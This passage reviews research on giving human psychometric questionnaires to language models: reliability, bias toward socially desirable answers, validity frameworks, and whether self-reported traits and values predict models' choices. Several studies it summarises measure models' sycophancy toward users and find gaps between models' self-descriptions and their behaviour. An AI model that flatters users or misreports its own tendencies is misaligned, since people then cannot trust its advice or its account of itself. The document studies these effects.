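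This seems to contradict Serapio-García and colleagues, who obtained high alphas with the same balanced IPIP-NEO, but both results can be right. The studies used different models and different kinds of respondents. When one model plays both the shelter worker and a more selfish character, the two can answer very differently while each stays consistent. Models that aren't playing anyone may differ little in personality.

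The 81% to 90% figure describes the differences between models, not how much of each answer is bias. If developers had trained all their models to be equally agreeable, even a small bias would explain nearly all the remaining differences. But the bias was not small in most of these models. Averaged over the tests, it was 0.48 for models with downloadable weights, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average human profile.

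### Looking good and claiming feelings

Balanced statements can't remove a bias toward socially desirable answers. A model with this bias will agree that it helps others and disagree that it is selfish, which gives it a high agreeableness score with no sign of bias. Meyer and colleagues point out that socially desirable answering appears in the trait part of their calculation.

In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more desirable answers when given many Big Five statements at once, which made the personality test easier to recognize. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations. Reversing the statements reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

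In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaires' main scores, even though the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and trouble controlling emotions. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience and less likely to give socially desirable answers.

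One model could therefore score higher than another on both empathy and emotional difficulty because it is more likely to agree that it has feelings. This explanation is only partial, since human ratings of the statements, including how much they concerned inner life and how desirable agreement would be, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly statements were related to the dimension. Two models from the same company could also score far apart, as GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3.

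### Do the five traits appear?

Answers to a Big Five questionnaire should form five groups, with the answers within each group rising and falling together. In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues had models complete a newer version of the Big Five Inventory 100 times with different personas. No model's answers formed the five groups found in people's answers, and only GPT-4 even partly separated ordinary statements from reversed ones.

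When psychologists take a test to a new population, they check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait give the same pattern of answers whichever group they belong to. Suppose agreeing with "I worry a lot" is closely tied to neuroticism in people, but mainly to a willingness to claim feelings in models. The same answer would then mean different things in the two groups, and comparing their average scores would be misleading.

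Models can reproduce much of the structure of human answers when they are given trait scores. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) based these scores on how the Big Five traits vary together in people. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, the simulated answers scored 0.99 against the human structure for statements the models had seen in training, and 0.85 to 0.87 for new ones. Two halves of a human sample, compared with each other, scored 0.99 on the new statements. This is promising for simulating populations, but the researchers supplied the human trait pattern.

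### Wording and order

Small changes to the prompt can also alter the result. Lin describes a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. Personality profiles have changed when researchers labeled the answers with letters instead of numbers or reversed the scale.

The order of answer options affects people too. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), reversing the options for a question about interest in politics reduced the share of people choosing the first category by about 4.4 percentage points. The effects in models varied in size and direction, so a correction that works for one model may worsen another's results.

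### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked reliability and validity in the same study. They treated each of 17 models as one respondent, without assigning characters, and compared questionnaire scores with performance on a practical task:

| Concept | Questionnaire | Practical task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended" | write reference letters for men and women who are otherwise alike |
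| Racism | 8 questions about Black people's position in society | recommend neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race |
| Morality | the Moral Foundations Questionnaire | give advice on everyday moral dilemmas |

The reliability tests involved rewording the statements, reversing the order of the answers and ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Rewording changed many answers, but most models were about as consistent as the 144 people who took both versions. This standard was fairly lenient, because a model failed only if its consistency would have made it an outlier among the people.

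Most models kept at least three quarters of their answers when only the punctuation changed, but reversing the order of the options changed more answers. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers after the reversal, while the larger Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, kept 86% on sexism, 70% on racism and 62% on morality. Some of the changes may have been random, since the models ran at their default settings, which allow different answers to the same prompt.

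Scores on the questionnaires were related to each other as psychologists would expect. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and models that valued authority more tended to agree more with protective stereotypes of women (0.43). Models that valued fairness more tended to be less hostile towards women (−0.37). With only 17 models, none of these correlations would reach significance in a standard two-sided test.

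On the practical tasks, however, the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour was weakly positive or negative for all three concepts. Some of the models with the best questionnaire scores on racism gave the most unequal housing advice, which Jung and colleagues measured as the difference in neighbourhood quality between recommendations to white and Black users. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this difference rose from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest.

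The smallest models may look fair because they ignore the content of the prompt, including the user's race. Gemma 3 1B had a difference of only 0.01, but it also changed every answer on the racism questionnaire when the order of the options was reversed, so it may have been choosing by position.

The evidence on sexism is weaker because of how the researchers scored the letters. They counted words stereotypically associated with men or women, and their published list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman would contain more of these words than an otherwise identical letter about a man, because "her" replaces both "his" and "him". The housing task doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that a model with a reassuring questionnaire score can still treat people unequally.

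Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training when a request to write a letter or recommend a neighbourhood does not. If so, the questionnaire would measure how the model responds to an obviously sensitive question.

### Steady answers

Newer and larger models often answer more consistently. In one part of *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people gave matching answers to reworded questions about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for one model, Scout, and 100% for the other eight. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in proprietary models, which matched the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

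This answers part of the criticism, because a score that changes with the punctuation can't measure anything well. But the steadier models gave more uniform answers than people do. Scout's repeated answers varied less than people's, yet it agreed with opposing personality statements more often than people did.

Lin compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It gives the same maximum reading every time, from which we learn the thermometer's limit but little about the water. Questionnaire statements also appear all over the internet, so a model may have learned which answers usually go together and reliably repeat that pattern.

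A good test of a personality questionnaire is whether a model's scores stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, and whether they agree with other evidence about the same trait. This is a better test than whether a prompt can change the scores at all, which critics sometimes cite as a problem with models, since a person can also fill in a questionnaire as somebody else.

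### Lin's dual-validity framework

Lin's framework combines two kinds of validity. Psychologists who design tests work out what a score means by examining the test's content, how respondents arrive at their answers, how the answers relate to each other, what else the scores are related to and the consequences of using the scores. Experimenters ask whether a change in one thing caused a change in another, whether the result would hold elsewhere, whether the manipulation and outcome represent the intended concepts and whether the statistics are sound.

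In one experiment Lin describes, researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8 in the prompt, and at first higher prices made a purchase more likely. The model's answers seemed to reflect changes in competitors' prices and other conditions as well, so the experiment no longer tested price alone. A prompt that gives a simulated person a lower income might likewise lead a model to infer a different education or neighbourhood, and either could change how it plays that person.

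Applied to agreeableness, Lin's rule that stronger claims need more evidence might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| A model can identify agreeable behaviour in transcripts | its labels are accurate and don't depend on the wording of the prompt |
| The model is agreeable | its scores are reliable, reflect agreeableness and aren't produced by the test conditions |
| The model responds as agreeable people do | its answers also match data from a specified group of people, across different prompts and tasks |
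| The model shows how agreeableness works in people | its internal processes also tell us something about human thinking |

Serapio-García and colleagues had models play characters and compared the resulting correlations with human research, which provides evidence related to the third claim. But they didn't compare the models' answers with those of people who fit the 50 descriptions. Meyer and colleagues' results mainly challenge the second claim.

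### Keep, revalidate or replace?

Serapio-García and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *MindShift* support using tests designed for people on models whose answers meet the usual statistical standards. This lets researchers draw on decades of work on people and compare results directly. The weakness of this approach is that researchers have to create the variation the standards require, and a coherent set of personas can be enough to meet the standards.

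Lin would require new evidence for each kind of claim. Jung and colleagues want researchers to adapt human tests, check them against realistic tasks, and state what they are treating as the respondent. Meyer and colleagues recommend either fully balanced questionnaires or a statistical model that separates bias from trait. Ultimately, they want tests designed for language models.

Sühr and colleagues go further in their position paper and call for an end to evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They would start from the ways models actually differ, which might include traits that make no sense for people. They would drop human traits such as anxiety if these turn out to be meaningless for models.

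New tests would face some of the same difficulties. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether a model is an individual or a population, or what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variations on the same few. Even a questionnaire designed for models may not describe their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

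A human concept can be useful for describing models even if its questionnaire fails, so researchers don't always need a new concept. Lin reports that Haoran Ye and colleagues inferred models' values from text the models wrote freely instead of from ratings. The results largely reproduced Schwartz's circle, which ordinary value questionnaires had failed to reproduce with models. Lin also proposes redefining human concepts for computers. Conscientiousness, for example, could mean that a model organises its work systematically and keeps to a goal, without implying that it has self-discipline.

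## Do questionnaire scores predict what models do?

Suppose a model describes itself as agreeable on a questionnaire. To check the score's predictive validity, researchers could look at an action, such as whether the model gives Luis another month to pay when it plays Dana, or a recommendation, such as whether it advises a real user in Dana's position to wait. They could also describe the loan and see whether the model picks "wait another month" from a list, which is another multiple-choice answer. Researchers have called all three behaviour, but most of the evidence concerns recommendations and multiple-choice answers. Scores for broad traits and values usually predict even these poorly.

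### Steady traits, unpredictable behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first examined how training changes the way models describe themselves. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and sticking to goals) to six small base models and their instruction-trained versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different system prompts and levels of randomness. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as it does in people.

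The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from experiments on people:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- Bias: it pairs names associated with different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: it answers factual questions, rates its confidence, then reviews the answers and rates its confidence again.
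- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion.

The expected direction of each link between a trait and a task came from research on people, which finds, for example, that extraverted people tend to take more risks and agreeable people tend to conform more. About 24% of the links were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so the traits did seem to have some connection with behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the human direction, where chance would give 50%, so the human research could not be used to predict, for example, whether a higher agreeableness score meant more sycophancy or less. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

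However, the study's design makes a link hard to find. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing its repeated runs. In effect, they tested whether GPT-4o was more sycophantic under the settings in which it rated itself as more agreeable. Instruction training had already removed much of that variation, so the analysis is a poor test of whether models with high scores behave differently from models with low scores.

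A persona prompt avoids this problem because it changes the scores a great deal. The researchers told models to be agreeable, then checked whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had received the prompt. The coefficient for agreeableness on the questionnaire was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

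That contrast is a little less clear than it seems, because the sycophancy result varied across the three ways the researchers wrote the persona. The coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the effect was significant in at least one case. A self-regulation persona also raised self-reported self-regulation without a clear effect on the card game.

In simulated negotiations, by contrast, an agreeable label greatly changed the outcomes. Being agreeable obviously affects how someone haggles over a salary, but an agreeable person can still keep their own view of a moral dilemma. The card game comes closest to an action, since the model's choice affects its score. The sycophancy task compares two answers to the same question, and the honesty task uses confidence ratings, which are a kind of self-report.

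### Asking about one specific behaviour

Most of the same team later suspected that they had used the wrong questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviours, while intentions correlate at about 0.47.

They turned to the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, intentions lead to acts, and an intention depends on a person's attitude to the act, what they think others expect and how much control they think they have. A questionnaire based on the theory names the specific act and its context. For this game, it might include "I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

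The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each questionnaire had two versions that described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. They collected about 54 pairs of self-reports and behaviour per model and task, with the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in separate ones. The table shows the main correlations, along with how well each model's self-reports and behaviour matched between the two arrangements:

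| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-reports across arrangements | Behaviour across arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlations for honesty, sycophancy and the card game averaged 0.40, which is similar to the figure for people. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Three of the 88 correlations with Big Five traits were significant, when about four would be expected by chance.

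The last two columns help explain why the link for sycophancy vanished in separate conversations. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questionnaire had been changing their behaviour, because models that evaluated a policy, such as going along with the user, tended to adopt it without being told to. In a new conversation, the questionnaire could no longer influence them.

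A benchmark designer could easily make the mistake of giving a model the questionnaire and the role-play in the same conversation. If a model rates the statement "I intend to give Luis more time" and then plays Dana in that conversation, Dana's patience may be partly the result of the question. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict how a model will behave in use.

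For honesty, most of the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour remained. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model's attitude to expressing confidence and its actual confidence ratings both come from its training. The two measures are also similar, because the "behaviour" is also a rating.

The link for implicit bias also survived, but models that stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias sorted them in a more stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show it more. The scoring could also contribute. The researchers reversed the behaviour score depending on which of two opposite policies the questionnaire described. Even a model that always endorsed the unbiased policy and always showed the same bias could therefore produce a strong negative correlation.

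Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. For one Qwen model, the link fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones, so a strong link within a conversation didn't mean that a model's self-reports would predict its behavior in another. Giving the models 30 different character descriptions usually made their self-reports more consistent between conversations. But it did not restore the link in any of the nine models that had lost it, and it weakened the link for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

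### Situational judgement tests

A situational judgement test describes a concrete situation and asks which action to take. Employers have long used such tests to select staff, reasoning that they learn more from a candidate's choice in a realistic situation than from agreement with a statement like "I work well under pressure". The tests also suit language models because many people now ask models what to do in such situations.

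In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built STAR, a test of this kind, at Google. They started with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote 155 as general advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to do so. Gemini 3 then turned each piece of advice into 16 dilemmas, each with one action that follows the advice and one that goes against it.

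Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 passed. When the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 dilemmas so that they no longer matched, the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, which is good evidence that the checkers were paying attention. Ten other people then chose the better action in each dilemma or marked the two as about equal. Each of 25 models gave 20 free-text recommendations per dilemma, and another model matched each recommendation to an action.

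Suppose Dana asks an assistant whether to raise the debt with Luis tonight or wait for him to mention it. Raising it tonight is the assertive action. The trait-positive rate is the share of responses that favour this action. If eight of ten people and 12 of a model's 20 responses favour it, the rates are 0.8 and 0.6. The model has directional alignment with people if

(human rate − 0.5) × (model rate − 0.5) > 0

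Here the product is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the model leans the same way as people, but less strongly. If only eight of its 20 responses favoured raising the debt, the product would be −0.03 and the model would fail. Taubenfeld and colleagues apply this measure only where at least 80% of people agree, because divided opinion has no clear direction for the model to match.

Some leading models still went against the human consensus in 15% to 20% of these dilemmas, and small models often did little better than chance when the consensus was weaker. In one example, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, although all the human raters preferred to wait.

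Where people were evenly divided, repeated responses from a single model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, and ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time. Switching to another model may therefore add little variety, as with generated stories.

The researchers also had the models rate their agreement with the rewritten statements and compared these ratings with the models' recommendations. They used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a strong consensus could override a model's usual tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

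The midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to a rate of 50%, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models misdescribe themselves. The rankings are better evidence. Models with higher self-reported scores often didn't recommend the corresponding actions more than models with lower scores. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with more recommendations that followed it, and for several traits it went with fewer.

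STAR measures recommendations, and a cautious person may still advise a friend to take a chance. The prompt also required the models to recommend only one action, in at most two sentences. Without these instructions, most models often hedged. The results therefore show which way a model leans when a user insists on a clear answer, which may differ from the advice it usually gives.

### Police officers who fill in questionnaires

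*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link between questionnaires and other tests, but its respondents were characters. Experts wrote 20 situations that a police officer might face, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait. A language model varied details such as urgency and threat level, then revised responses that seemed to express more than one trait.

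The researchers also generated police officer personas from demographic data, summaries of police memoirs and eight character types, such as the cooperative "Reciprocator" and the disengaged "Avoider". Models played these officers and chose one response in each situation. Most of the results come from a small model, Gemma 3 4B.

Yost and colleagues conclude that situational tests predict behaviour better than questionnaires do. Agreeableness on the situational test correlated at 0.70 with results on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for agreeableness on a self-report questionnaire. The two ways of measuring a trait correlated with each other at only 0.25 to 0.35.

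The results support the comparison, but EmoBench is also a multiple-choice test. They therefore show that a character's choices on one test predict its answers on another, not what it would do during a long argument with a suspect. The situation explained 38.9% of the variation in choices, while the average effect of the persona explained 3.8%, so a single choice by one of these officers is much better evidence about the situation than about the officer's general character.

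An officer can also choose only one of six responses, so choosing the agreeable one rules out the conscientious one, even if a real officer would want to be both. This may partly explain why warm traits such as agreeableness rose with EmoBench scores and fell with TruthfulQA scores, while conscientiousness and extraversion did the opposite.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Benchmarks also label characters with values, so it matters whether a model that endorses a value chooses actions that express it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested this with a framework called ValueActionLens. Its 132 scenarios combine 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion. For each scenario and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

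Seven models first stated whether they agreed with each value in each scenario, then separately chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps between the stated values and the choices. The average alignment score was 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the models' choices contradicted their stated values in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

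Both results are correct because the alignment score is an F1 score, which ignores one kind of agreement. Here it equals

2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

where *B* is the number of pairs in which the model rejects the value both times, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Pairs in which the model endorses the value both times don't count at all, although they are by far the most common. GPT-4o-mini had 1,144 mismatches, so its score implies that it rejected the value both times in about 740 pairs and endorsed it both times in about 5,500.

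Simple agreement has the opposite problem, because models endorse most values and their statements and choices would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo when calculated from the published figures. GPT-4o-mini's stated values therefore helped predict its choices, though far from perfectly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's were of little use.

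Some of the mismatches are also debatable. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but many managers who dislike dominating people do all of these things. An "action" in this framework is a choice between two written sentences, so the result also depends on how attractive each one sounds.

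*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called VALACT-15K, which is based on 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit about careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote an action for each of the ten Schwartz values. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions, each with four options that represent different values.

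Ten models and 55 people answered a standard values questionnaire and the scenario questions. The researchers excluded people who failed too many attention checks, which left 47. For each group, they compared how highly it rated the ten values with how often it chose them. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so both groups had a gap of similar size between stated and chosen values. Because each correlation uses only ten values, the difference is too small to suggest that models are less consistent than people.

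The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between their value profiles. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. But the average person's profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the options themselves. In one scenario, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to a new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, without consulting the mother. She could insist on being consulted, arrange a talk about their earlier agreement, focus on the boy's fun or appeal to family traditions. Arranging a talk sounds sensible whatever one's values. If the options for some values are usually more sensible than those for others, people and models will often choose those options without necessarily ranking the values highly.

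Huang and colleagues also gave four models values as instructions. When told to pick the option that best expressed a given value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they were less accurate, by up to 6.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. The researchers call this "role-play resistance", but it could also be good role-play, since someone who cares deeply about achievement wouldn't choose the ambitious option in every family dispute. Accuracy still stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a value label can strongly affect what a model chooses from a list, though these results don't show whether it has the same effect in an open conversation.

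### Recognising what a question measures

None of these studies fully explains why a model can answer a questionnaire coherently and then make choices unrelated to its answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models recognise which trait or value a statement is about. "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. A question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend may also reveal agreeableness, but its wording gives no clue to the trait.

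Song and colleagues compared questionnaires with the probability that a model would write particular replies. They used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. If people who value security tended to identify with a reply, the reply was labelled "security". The researchers then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, and ranked the values and traits by these probabilities.

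Two versions of the same questionnaire gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five traits. Rankings from the replies correlated with those from the questionnaires at only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits. The trait correlations are particularly noisy because each compares the order of just five traits, and those for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. Still, the difference between the two sets of correlations was statistically significant for both values and traits.

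People's questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they would identify with, even among people whose answers the researchers hadn't used to label the replies. The low correlations in models are therefore unlikely to mean that the replies are unrelated to the values.

To test their explanation, the researchers asked models whether a given item measured a given trait or value. The models did well on questionnaire statements, with average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, but very badly on the replies, scoring 0.09. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaires to make the trait or value being measured less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The rewrite reduced the share of variation in a model's Big Five answers explained by the trait a statement measured from 49% to 24%. The effect on the values questionnaire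 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Obvious wording explains part of the coherence, at least for the Big Five, but it also makes questionnaires a less reliable way to check persona prompts. When Song and colleagues told models to be, for example, a man, a woman or someone over 80, the models' questionnaire answers shifted much as the values of these groups differ in a large European survey. The average similarity was 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the models' replies, it was −0.03. Varied questionnaire answers are therefore weak evidence that different personas will talk differently.

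The probability of a reply is closer to ordinary use than a rating is, but the model is still scored on replies that someone else chose, not ones it wrote. Longer replies also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more words. The main result held when the researchers corrected for length, and they found that at least one of the five replies was usually about as likely as replies the models wrote themselves.

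### Does a model know itself?

A model's self-report may predict its behaviour only because it reflects how AI assistants usually behave, rather than any special knowledge the model has of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests this by checking whether other sources predict the model's behaviour equally well.

A model's answers about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was higher for answers that other models gave about themselves (0.35) and for answers about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than other models' behaviour. So if GPT-4o correctly predicts that it will give users cautious advice, this may be because most assistants give cautious advice.

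Questions written specifically for models can still fail to predict what models do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* finds a gap between models' self-reports and people's ratings of the same models' open-ended responses. The raters agreed with one another less than psychologists usually require for judging individuals, which would weaken any correlation between the ratings and the self-reports. But keeping only the more accurate raters, or those who took longer, didn't change the result, so careless rating is unlikely to be the main explanation.

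In *Strangers to Themselves*, training a model on records of its own behaviour sometimes helped it predict that behaviour. But the training also changed how the model behaved, so the records no longer described it accurately.
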